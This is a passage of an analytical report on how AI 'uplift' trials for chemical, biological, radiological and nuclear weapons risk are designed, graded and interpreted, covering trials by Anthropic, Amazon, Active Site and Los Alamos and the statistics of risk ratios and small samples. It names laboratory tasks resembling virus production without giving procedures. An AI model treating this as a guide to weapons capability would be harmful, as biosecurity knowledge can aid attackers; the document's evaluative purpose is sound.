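A written plan is closer to what an attacker would need, because the writer has to work out which problems need solving. Anthropic has run several trials of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises the design. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric of key steps.

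According to Gupta and colleagues' survey of past trials, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as controls on average, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. These are ratios of scores, not success rates, so they don't mean that 2.53 times as many people could have acquired a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues list the Opus result as statistically significant and the Sonnet result as not significant.

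Such ratios can also be unstable. In their list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, had a ratio of 2.1 in its own trial but 1.5 in the later trial with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The model had not got worse, and with groups this small, the control group alone could explain the change. Suppose eight controls average 20 points and the model group averages 50, a ratio of 2.5. If one control participant had scored 60 instead of 20, the control average would be 25 and the ratio would fall to 2.0. When several models share one control group, an unusually weak set of controls makes all of them look more dangerous.

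Anthropic nevertheless acted on the trial's results by releasing Opus 4 with stricter protections, including measures to stop the model from helping with weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution, taken because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give such help to people with basic scientific training. A trial with 8 to 10 people per group is a reasonable basis for that decision, because an estimate too imprecise to rule out large effects is a good reason for caution, though it would be a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

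In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial of biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology procedure that others had already published. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview without safeguards. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 "critical failures", any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

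Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. They were also significantly better than the protocols from the internet-only group. Yet the best had two critical failures, and nobody produced a complete protocol. The trial therefore found uplift in scores but none in the rate of producing a protocol that could work, which was zero in every arm. The choice of outcome matters for policy because scores can give early warning, rising well before anybody can do the whole task.

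Anthropic's warning level was an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures, so the result was far from triggering a warning. An average is an odd choice, though, because it can hide individual successes. If one person in four wrote a flawless protocol and the rest had six critical failures each, the group would average 4.5 and would not trigger the warning.

The April card also gives reason for caution in comparing separate trials. An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than the later group using the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three. That difference, or chance variation in groups of ten, could easily hide an improvement between models or make it look like a decline.

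In another exercise described as an uplift trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts judged each plan on its chance of success and on how much the model had helped, and rated no plan highly on both. There was no control arm, so the experts had to guess what each biologist would have done without the model. The result is evidence about the quality of the plans, which still had technical gaps, but it does not estimate uplift.

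By September, Anthropic was relying on exercises of that sort. The human results in its system card for Mythos 5.1 come from expert ratings and a tabletop exercise, neither of which compared people with the model to people without it. In the tabletop exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in language models, designed a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of the two specialist teams from those of the three generalist teams. Since every team had the model, this shows that generalists with a model can come close to specialists with a model, but not how close they would have come without it. Of the nine participants who gave a view, seven thought the task would have been impossible without the model, though they had not tried it that way.

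Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. That is a fair reason to save money on a minor release, but it is less convincing when the assessment is close. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its higher threshold, for help with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In an outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to scale up its studies with people and to commission independent ones. Anthropic released a newer model, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

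### Amazon's trial

Amazon's study is far larger than any of these. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, invited more than 7,000 people, registered more than 2,000 and ended with 527 participants, though the group sizes they report add up to 531. The study covered four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model was unreleased, and participants knew it only by an alias.

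The trial aimed to recruit people with a little relevant education. For the first three domains, participants needed at least one completed university-level course in the subject, but could not have finished a degree or minor in it. For the nuclear domain, they could have taken no more than two courses, and none were required. Gupta and colleagues argue that complete beginners could not act on a model's guidance, while experts could already plan an attack without it. The claim about beginners is plausible for today's chatbots. The claim about experts is more doubtful, because someone can have enough expertise to use a model well and still lack an essential skill that the model supplies. An estimate from this trial applies to people between these two groups, and uplift could be larger for people with more expertise.

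Everyone in a domain received the same fictional scenario, which fixed the weapon, the target and the budget, and planned the remaining stages. The trial therefore could not measure help with choosing a weapon or a target. Participants worked in three groups:

| Group | Day 1 (six hours) | Day 2 (four hours) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, crossover | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Revised it with the model | 178 |
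| B, control only | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Did not take part | 178 |
| C, treatment only | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part | 175 |

Gupta and colleagues call the design a randomised trial, but in describing the assignment they mention only that they tried to balance the groups by experience with language models.

They use these groups to estimate two kinds of uplift. "Generative" uplift is help with writing a plan from scratch, measured by comparing group C's plans with the first-day plans of groups A and B combined. "Revisionist" uplift is help with improving an existing plan, measured by comparing group A's second-day plans with its first-day plans.

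Two panels of experts scored every stage of each plan. Technical experts rated accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, and experts on terrorism and security rated the practical side, such as the chance of avoiding arrest. Both panels also estimated the chances that the whole plan would deliver the weapon and that it would cause mass casualties.

The model counts as giving "material uplift" if the difference on at least one of these measures is statistically significant at the 5% level, after correcting for the number of comparisons, and is at least 10% of the measure's range. That is about one point on the 11-point scales and ten percentage points on the likelihoods. Both conditions must hold for generative and for revisionist uplift.

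Fixing such a rule in advance is better than deciding afterwards what counts as a worrying result. However, because this rule requires both kinds of uplift, a model could greatly help people write plans from scratch and still pass as harmless if it did little for people who already had a plan. The double requirement also makes a real effect easier to miss. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting an effect, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. Correcting for multiple comparisons further reduces the chance of detection. Vaccaro and colleagues advise safety researchers to publish corrected and uncorrected results side by side, because strict corrections can hide real risks.

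The 10% requirement can exclude large increases in the most serious risks. If a model raised the chance of mass casualties from 1% to 10%, the danger would be ten times as great, but the increase would be only nine percentage points and would not count. The requirement can also be too easy to meet for a single stage of a plan. If a plan has five stages, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the whole plan has a 3.1% chance. Raising one stage to 60% would meet the requirement but increase the whole plan's chance to only 3.75%.

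Gupta and colleagues found material uplift in one domain, the radiological. They also reported several supporting measures for plans written with the model. The figures in brackets are the thresholds they set for each likelihood.

| Domain | Material uplift | Share rated expert-level | Likelihood of delivery | Likelihood of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
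| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not part of the scenario |

The chemical results show why a control arm is worth including. Graders rated 69% of the model's instruction as expert-level, about the same share as for radiological tasks, but people with the model did not write materially better plans than people with a search engine.

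The likelihoods describe how good the plans were with the model, not how much the model added. The thresholds they are compared with come from databases of past plots and thefts. The threshold for radiological delivery is 7%, based on 42 plots, of which three led to an actual release. The radiological plans exceeded it with a likelihood of 23%, but 23% would have fallen below the thresholds for the biological and chemical domains. Part of the contrast between domains therefore comes from the historical record rather than the model.

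After the trial, Amazon trained the model further on the kinds of request that had produced the radiological uplift and updated its content filters. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded their criteria.

### A second day without a control group

The revisionist estimate has a flaw that a larger sample would not cure. Group A had the model on the second day, but it also had four more hours, a night's rest and the chance to reread its own work. No group came back for a second day without the model. The change in group A's scores therefore combines two effects:

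day 2 with the model − day 1 = (day 2 with the model − day 2 without it) + (day 2 without it − day 1)

The first bracket is the uplift that Gupta and colleagues want to measure. The second is what people would have gained by revising with a search engine, which the trial does not measure. Suppose plans averaged 4.0 on the first day and 5.2 on the second. The gain of 1.2 points would meet the 10% requirement. But if people with only a search engine would have reached 4.9, the model would have added only 0.3 points, which is too little to meet it.

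The remedy is to invite group B back to revise its plans with the search engine, then subtract its improvement from group A's. The 178 people in group B had already written plans, so this would have required only one more session each and grading the revised plans. The subtraction would also remove changes common to both groups, such as tiredness or growing familiarity with the form participants filled in.

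Extra time usually improves a plan, so the revisionist figures probably overstate the model's effect. The radiological finding is the most secure, because Gupta and colleagues also found significant generative uplift on the technical measures in that domain, and the generative comparison has a proper control group. In the chemical domain, the security experts' ratings improved on revision, but the technical ratings showed no uplift. A second day's thought could produce that pattern without any help from the model. Gupta and colleagues also report that in at least one domain the two kinds of uplift were significant in opposite directions, and conclude that writing and revising are different skills. They may be, but if the gain was in revision, the extra session would explain it just as well.

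A small improvement after revision is easier to interpret than a large one. If a second day and the model together barely improved the plans, the model can't have added much, unless the plans would have got worse without it.

### What graders add to the estimate

The score a written plan receives depends on the judgement of the people who mark it. In Amazon's study, two technical and two security experts marked each plan, and another expert joined them if their scores differed by at least 3 points on the 11-point scales or 30 points on the likelihoods. The final score was an average.

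Random disagreement between graders makes the estimated effect less precise but does not bias it. The variance of the scores is the true variance between plans plus the variance between graders divided by the number of graders per plan. If both variances are 4, the total is 8 with one grader per plan, 6 with two and 5 with four. The sample a trial needs is proportional to this total, so moving from one grader to two reduces the required sample by a quarter. Each further grader helps less, because adding graders does not reduce the true variance between plans.

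Consistent differences between graders are more serious. A lenient grader who marks more plans from the model arm will create false uplift, so researchers should spread each grader's work evenly across the arms. Whole professions can differ as well. Amazon's technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties from the biological plans at 2.6%, and its security experts put it at 19.6%. Whether the result exceeded the 4% threshold depended on how Gupta and colleagues combined these estimates. They used the lower one, which fell below the threshold, but the average of the two, 11%, would have been well above it.

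Anthropic's experts have also disagreed. The September card describes ratings of Mythos 5.1 by three chemistry specialists. On a scale from 0 to 4, two gave it 3, meaning it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0, so the average of 2 matches none of their ratings.

Blinding protects against a different error, in which graders who know that a plan came from the model arm mark it up because of the model's reputation or mark it down out of distrust. Amazon's graders did not know which plans had a model's help, and staff removed giveaway remarks before the plans reached them. Style is harder to remove. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from people with models were about 38 words longer than those from controls and were much more likely to contain step-by-step lists. An experienced grader could learn to recognise this style, and even one who doesn't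 may give extra credit for a tidy, fluent plan that is no more workable than a rough one. Amazon's instructions made some allowance for this by telling graders to be generous about brief notes if the writer could evidently have supplied the detail. Researchers could check the blinding by asking graders to guess each plan's arm and seeing whether they did better than chance.

Even careful grading cannot establish whether a plan would work. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the plans and that the experts' ratings are projections. Anthropic makes a similar point about its virology trial, saying that there would be a large gap between writing a protocol that earns full marks and carrying it out in the laboratory, because the procedure is difficult even for experts. A written plan does not show whether the person has the manual skill to carry it out, which materials will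 turn out to be unobtainable, or which steps will fail for no obvious reason.

These omissions could make paper trials overstate or understate the risk. A model may help people write down steps that they could never perform. But a real attacker would not have to stop after six hours or hand in a finished document, and could go back to the model each time something went wrong.

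## Outcomes measured in a laboratory

Active Site, an American research non-profit, ran the eight-week laboratory trial of summer 2025 that Hong and colleagues report. The trial is the main evidence on whether language models help beginners with hands-on biology. Luca Righetti, a co-author, described running it in an article for the evaluation organisation METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for the LAB-Bench question set, but it took a team of four people more than a year.

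### Eight weeks at the bench

Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates. About half came from biological sciences, so "novice" here means someone who has little laboratory practice but may know some biology. An independent statistician assigned 77 people to the model arm and 76 to the control arm, using a public source of random numbers that made tampering easy to detect. Both arms then had 39 four-hour sessions.

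Participants had five tasks, starting with pipetting (measuring out very small volumes of liquid). The three "core" tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and producing a harmless virus. Together, these three resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The last task was to measure a quantity of RNA.

The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They worked alone, with safety training but no technical help, and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

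Participants knew which arm they were in, but the people assessing their work did not. Each participant submitted samples under a secret code. Two coordinators, who took no part in the assessment or analysis, collected the samples and mixed the two arms together before testing. Instruments took most of the measurements, so the results depended far less on a grader's judgement than scores for written plans do.

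Hong and colleagues registered the trial publicly before participants started, with success at all three core tasks as the main outcome. They registered the detailed analysis plan after the trial had begun, but before they knew who was in which arm. So few people passed the pipetting test that on the second day the researchers added an easier mark for moving on to other tasks. After the trial, they cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because the small amounts of material they had supplied limited what anyone could produce. The new mark matched what their own staff could achieve. They still did not know who was in which arm, so they could not have chosen the mark to favour one, but the change affects how many people count as having succeeded.

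### What the two arms achieved

Four of the 77 people in the model arm (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 controls (6.6%). The test was one-sided, so it could detect only a benefit from the model. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 76% of the time (p = 0.759). Because there were only nine successes in the whole trial, the comparison could easily have missed a sizeable effect in either direction.

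The researchers also recorded success at each task, and for the last four tasks they reported how many people reached a "milestone", a partial result defined in advance.

| Task | Success, model arm | Success, control arm | Milestone, model arm | Milestone, control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | – | – |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 75% | 64% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 29% | 24% |
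| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 13% | 13% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 18% | 9% |

The model arm had a higher success rate in every task except cloning, although none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The largest difference was in cell culture, where the model arm also succeeded about six days sooner (p = 0.02). Those who succeeded needed a median of three attempts with the model and four without it.

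The six-day figure is a difference in average time to success over a window of about 53 days, with anyone who never succeeded counted as taking the whole window. It therefore reflects both faster and more frequent success. If ten more people in every hundred succeeded halfway through the window, the average would fall by about 2.7 days even if nobody else got any faster. Hong and colleagues planned this analysis before unblinding, but as an exploratory one.

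### Why the steps and the final result disagree

Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it, and counted how many people in each arm got that far. The model arm was ahead at 21 of the 22. The only exception was the final step of cloning. (Active Site's plain-language summary counts 17 steps, with the model arm ahead at 16 and the same exception.)

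The main outcome looks so different partly because it required several successes from the same person. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had completed the core sequence. In the model arm, 12 people succeeded at cloning and 14 at virus production, but only four did both. In the control arm, 14 succeeded at cloning and nine at virus production, and five did both. The model arm's five additional successes at virus production did not improve its main outcome because so few of the people in that arm who produced virus had also succeeded at cloning. Active Site points out that when only about 6% of people succeed, one or two lucky participants can change the result substantially.

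A lead at 21 of 22 steps sounds overwhelming, like a coin that lands heads 21 times in 22 tosses. But anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so a single early advantage shows up again and again. Suppose that 64 people in one arm and 48 in the other start a task, and that half of those remaining drop out at each later step:

64, 32, 16, 8, 4

48, 24, 12, 6, 3

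The first arm leads at all five steps, but the arms differ only in how many people started. By the last step, the lead shrinks to one person, which no test could distinguish from chance. A model that mainly helped people get started would produce this pattern, with clear differences early on and almost none in final success.

It is fairer to summarise each task as a whole. Hong and colleagues estimated the probability that access to the models helped people get further on each of the four tasks. The estimates ranged from 81% to 96%, which is decent evidence of some help, but much weaker than it appears from the count of 21 out of 22.

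The choice of steps also affected the result. Hong and colleagues had registered the milestones in advance, and ten people in each arm reached the one for virus production. The exploratory 22-step breakdown used an easier intermediate mark for virus production, and the model arm was ahead on that mark.

Whether progress on the early steps matters for risk depends on what stops people later. Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. This is reasonable if participants simply ran out of time, since an attacker need not stop after eight weeks. But if the last steps require something that neither the model nor more practice supplies, reaching them sooner does little to help an attacker.

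### What the laboratory left out

The trial was more realistic than a written test but still made the work easier. It gave participants a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, so it did not test whether they could have obtained the equipment and materials themselves. The cloning task was simpler than most real cloning. The tasks were also separate, and people attempting virus production received the DNA they needed instead of having to use what they had made in the cloning task. Passing all three core tasks therefore did not show that someone could combine them into one continuous project.

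Participants also could not study at home, email an expert or ask a friend, which made the work harder than it might be for an attacker. METR adds that many of them may have been slow to learn to use the models well, and that outside developers may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. METR offers this as one possible explanation for the weak result.

Participants could also choose which tasks to work on, and the tasks opened at different times. Hong and colleagues warn that this makes the results for individual tasks hard to interpret. Because participants were assigned at random, everyone in one arm can still be fairly compared with everyone in the other, but this comparison doesn't show how the model produced a difference. For example, 53 people in the model arm succeeded at cell culture and 42 in the control arm, so more people with the model qualified to attempt virus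 production. Part of the model arm's lead in virus production may come from its lead in cell culture, and the model may have given little help with virus production itself.

### The pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, smaller pilot of the same kind of comparison. The participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, with no wet-lab experience. Five had internet access, and the other five had both internet access and ChatGPT o1, a model first released in 2024. All ten attempted the same three-day procedure, which was meant to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Anyone who failed could try once more.

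| Measure | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Protein confirmed by laboratory analysis | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

All three comparisons favour ChatGPT, but they are very weak evidence that it helped. Even on the first attempt, where the gap was largest, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in ChatGPT's favour about 26% of the time. Experts also gave brief help to people who were stuck, so the success rates are higher than they would have been without that help.

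Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a formal test of success against failure does not make sense in such studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is too hard to measure. They therefore do not think a larger sample is the main thing these studies need. They would divide a procedure into segments, let everyone attempt each segment even after failing the one before, and record the number and type of mistakes along with success. They also want observations of how people use the model to count as much as the numbers. In early sessions, for instance, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. From this observation, a developer could learn about a weakness in the model and a point at which they might restrict its help, which they could not learn from a record of who passed and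 who failed.

The Active Site trial supports part of this argument. Its main outcome revealed little, but its records of steps, materials and conversations revealed a good deal about where people went wrong. Still, Romero-Severson and colleagues go too far in dismissing formal tests. If a study has dozens of measures and no main outcome, researchers can emphasise whichever measures suit them, and the virus production results show how much can depend on the threshold chosen. Researchers can avoid this problem with little extra work by choosing one main outcome in advance and still recording everything else.

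They recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, which leaves room to detect uplift. This works well if the model enables many people to complete the task. If the task remains nearly impossible even with the model, both arms score close to zero and the comparison provides little information about uplift, as happened with Active Site's core sequence. Scoring segments of the task separately is better protection, because some segments will be neither too easy nor too hard.

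### Reopening the cloning results

The models might have been expected to help most with cloning, because participants had to make choices at a desk before any hands-on work. They had to decide which of the supplied pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. In the original data, 60 people in the model arm requested materials and 56 of them requested the correct ones, but only 12 finally succeeded. Most of the failures therefore seem to have happened during the hands-on work.

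That reading depended on what counted as a correct request. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, went back to participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They found that many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and had then used the wrong ones. They therefore reclassified people by what they used in their last attempt. This gives a different account of where the 77 people in the model arm stopped:

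| Furthest point reached in cloning | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces with the wrong method | 4 |
| Made both choices correctly but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only the 29 people in the last two rows could have succeeded in the laboratory. The other 31 who requested materials would have failed however good their technique was.

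The models often gave incorrect advice in the conversations, which may explain why so many people chose badly. Hong and colleagues had noticed this too. People in the model arm submitted their first request for cloning materials sooner than controls did, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones. Between the second week and the eighth, model users became less convinced that the models were helping, while controls became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

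### Why 12 out of 29 is not an effect

Twelve successes among 29 people is 41%, about twice the 21% rate among the original 56. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate at the hands-on stage "could be as high as" 41%. They acknowledge that nobody can know whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed anyway, so the figure doesn't establish how often novices with good advice would succeed.

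If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices, and the results of the original 29 had stayed the same, there would have been between 12 and 43 successes. The total would have been 12 if none of the other 31 had the skill to finish, and 43 if all of them did. Applying the 41% rate to all 60 gives about 25, but this assumes that people who chose wrongly were as capable at the bench as people who chose correctly.

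That assumption is doubtful. Although access to a model was assigned at random, the people who made the right choices may have been more careful, more persistent or better at reasoning than the others. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes to analyse, people who scored higher on a reasoning test were clearly more likely to succeed, while prior experience of biology or language models made no detectable difference. If the same ability helps people make the right choices and work well at the bench, the 29 were an unusually able group.

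Using the last attempt adds another uncertainty. Someone might have chosen correctly at first, failed several times through clumsiness, concluded that the choice was wrong and switched to something worse. In the recount, this person would count as having failed at the desk, making the remaining group's bench work look better than it was.

The 41% also comes from the model arm alone, so it cannot be used to estimate the models' effect. Calculating the same rate for the control arm would not solve the problem. Suppose, for example, that each arm has 100 people, 20 of them able and 80 not. At the bench, able people succeed half the time and the others one time in ten. The model does not change these rates and helps only with the choices beforehand.

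| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Able people who choose correctly | 16 | 20 |
| Others who choose correctly | 10 | 60 |
| Successes at the bench | 8 + 1 = 9 | 10 + 6 = 16 |
| Success rate among those who chose correctly | 9 of 26 (35%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Success rate in the whole arm | 9% | 16% |

The model has raised overall success from 9% to 16% without changing anyone's bench skills. It appears to make bench work much worse among people who chose correctly, but their success rate falls only because the model helps more of the less able people choose correctly.

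The trial's randomised comparison is still 12 successes out of 77 with the models against 14 out of 76 without them. The recount gives a plausible reason why the models failed to help with cloning, but it does not change the size of the effect.

### The same decisions with newer models

Romero-Severson and colleagues had suggested using large laboratory studies to find where models help or fail, then turning those points into tests that researchers can run cheaply on each new model. The reanalysis did something similar. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mid-2025 models' serious mistakes and handled badly written prompts much better. They conclude that a new trial with current models could find more uplift.

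The finding about prompts may matter more than the corrected mistakes. Novices often leave out relevant details, as users did in the medical trial. A model that got better at working out what confused novices need could therefore help them much more, even if its score on expert-written questions hardly changed.

The prediction is reasonable, but it concerns the answers models give when researchers test the models alone. Correct choices would have removed one obstacle for the 31 people who chose wrongly, but would not necessarily have helped the 17 who chose correctly and still failed, or the 17 who never requested materials.

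Current models also struggle to plan an entire cloning project. On the benchmark *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026), the strongest model tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 27.0% of the tasks that required it to develop a protocol. The failed plans were often nearly complete but contained an error that an experienced biologist would have caught in a routine check. Missing basic knowledge was rarely the cause. These results are compatible with the reanalysis because the trial's cloning task was simplified. Given ten attempts at each task, GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of the 50 at least once, but a novice would still have to recognise which attempt was right.

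Results about language models also go out of date quickly. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on newer models and found that 44% had largely disappeared by September 2026. Most of those were failures that newer models no longer showed. The cloning mistakes of mid-2025 seem to be failures of this kind.

### Was hands-on skill the barrier?

Some commentators took the trial's main result to confirm that tacit knowledge protects against misuse. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to write down and usually acquire through practice, such as how a delicate movement should feel or how to tell when cells look unhealthy. If novices lack this knowledge, a model that communicates mostly in text can do little to help them. Participants' reports give this view some support. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful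 resource, ahead of any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may convey such skills better than reading instructions.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. SecureBio estimates that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure in the right order and on time takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier to novices, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, which people can learn from widely available material, and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. They point to the roughly 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the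 United States in 2022 and the thousands of students, some still at school, who enter an international biological engineering competition every year.

Those numbers show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but most of them had teachers. The Active Site trial is better evidence because its participants had no teachers. Its results differ by task. In cell culture, 55% of the controls succeeded within eight weeks without a model or a human instructor. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. The result supports Jia and colleagues' view, at least for one basic skill.

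The other tasks offer less support. Even after the recount, 17 of the 29 people who made both cloning choices correctly did not succeed. In virus production, where participants had the necessary DNA and had already shown that they could grow cells, most people failed in both arms. Some of these failures may have come from bad advice or lack of time, so they cannot all count as evidence of missing skill. The reanalysis shows that in one task, many failures originally attributed to lab work began with mistakes in planning, but it does not show that hands-on difficulty was unimportant.

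A future trial could separate these explanations by randomising participants a second time. Researchers would give half the people in each arm the correct choices at the start of the cloning task and leave the other half to work them out. If those given the correct choices succeeded far more often, wrong choices would be the main obstacle, and better models could remove it. If most of them still failed, the difficulty would lie in carrying out the work.

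## Estimating the average effect

In the invented trial, 12 of the 100 people with the model succeeded, compared with 4 of the 100 without it. Researchers can turn these counts into an estimate of the model's effect in three standard ways:

risk difference = 12% − 4% = 8 percentage points

risk ratio = 12% ÷ 4% = 3

odds ratio = (12 ÷ 88) ÷ (4 ÷ 96) ≈ 3.3

("Risk" is the statistician's word for the chance of any outcome, including a success.)

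The risk difference estimates the average treatment effect directly, because the average of a set of ones and zeros is the success rate. If 100 people like the participants got the model, about eight more of them should succeed than without it, or one for every 12 or 13. But the risk difference doesn't show the starting success rate. A rise from 50% to 58% is also 8 points, but it would be a small improvement on a task that half of people could already do.

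The risk ratio doesn't show how common success is. A rise from 0.004% to 0.012% gives the same ratio of 3 as the invented trial, but it adds only eight successes per 100,000 people. The ratio also depends on whether researchers count successes or failures. Failure in the invented trial fell only from 96% to 88%, a ratio of 0.92.

The odds ratio avoids that last problem, because counting failures instead of successes just inverts it. Many statistical models also produce it automatically. It is close to the risk ratio when success is rare but can be far larger when success is common. On one coding task in the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices averaged 0.778 with models and 0.167 without them. If these were success rates, the risk ratio would be 4.7 and the odds ratio more than 17, so reading the odds ratio as "17 times as likely to succeed" would greatly overstate the effect.

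The choice of measure can change which task shows the largest effect. In the Active Site laboratory trial, RNA measurement had the highest risk ratio (1.58) but a difference of only 3.8 percentage points. Cell culture had a lower ratio (1.25) but by far the largest difference, about 14 percentage points.

### Why 4.16, 2.53 and 1.42 cannot be ranked

Three figures from different trials look as though they belong on one scale:

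| Figure | Trial | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 4.16 | Zhang and colleagues, question sets | Odds of a correct answer |
| 2.53 | Anthropic, written plans with Claude Opus 4 | Average scores on a rubric |
| 1.42 | Hong and colleagues, laboratory tasks | Predicted chance of success at a typical task |

These numbers can't show whether models help most with questions, less with plans and least in the laboratory, as ranking them would suggest. The 4.16 converts to a rise in accuracy of about three and a half times, but the 2.53 is harder to convert because it compares scores, not chances of success.

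Suppose that plans average 20 marks without the model and 50 with it, a ratio of 2.5, and that scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. How much the chance of success rises depends on how many marks a plan needs to work:

| Marks needed | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Ratio of chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 98% | 2 |
| 40 | 9% | 75% | 8 |
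| 80 | 0.003% | 2.3% | About 700 |

If nobody in either group could reach the score needed to succeed, AI access would produce no extra successes, even with the same score ratio of 2.5.

A score ratio also depends on where the scale starts. If the rubric gave everyone 20 more marks for filling in the form, the averages would be 40 and 70. The difference would still be 30 marks, but the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.75 without anyone's plan changing.

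The trials also used different participants and different models, so even three risk ratios would not isolate the effect of the task. To compare tasks fairly, researchers would need to give the same kind of people the same models and use the same measure of success.

### A proposed standard: the uplift ratio

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio as the main measure for the whole field:

U = performance of people with the AI ÷ performance of people without it

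A ratio of 1 means the AI adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means it multiplies performance by five. They argue that the ratio is easy to understand and that, because it has no units, it allows comparisons between tasks measured in different ways. It is easy to understand, but removing the units doesn't make the quantities comparable, as the rubric example shows. Their list of past trials puts ratios of task scores, viability ratings and accuracy in one column, and a reader could easily mistake 2.5 in one row and 1.15 in another for amounts of the same thing.

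When nobody in the control group succeeds, the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as infinite and call it a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the AI has turned someone incapable of a harmful task into a viable threat. They say such a result warrants the highest level of scrutiny.

The idea makes sense for a person who truly could not have done the task. A trial, however, observes only how many controls succeeded, and that number can be zero by luck. Suppose that 5% of people can do a task and the model makes no difference. With 20 people in each arm:

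chance that no control succeeds = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

chance that at least one person with the model succeeds = 1 − 0.36 = 64%

chance of both = 0.36 × 0.64 ≈ 23%

A useless model would therefore produce an infinite ratio, the most alarming result possible, in almost a quarter of such trials. It would be equally likely to produce a ratio of zero, which would suggest that it had made people unable to do the task. In about 13% of trials, neither arm would have any successes, and the ratio would be undefined (zero divided by zero).

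Even when the flag is raised correctly, it doesn't show the size of the effect. If no control succeeds, the ratio is infinite whether one in a thousand participants with AI access succeeds or 900 do. It would be better to report the counts with an upper limit on the control success rate. No successes among 20 controls is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as 14%, which would mean that some people can do the task without the model. An infinite ratio from a small trial is a good reason to run a larger one, but it does not establish that the model has crossed a boundary.

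### One laboratory result on two scales

In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 77 people with access to models and 5 of the 76 controls completed all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues report the result as both a ratio and a difference, with 95% confidence intervals. If the trial were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value, so an interval shows, loosely, which effects the data do not rule out.

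| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Risk difference | −1.4 points | −9.9 to +6.9 points |

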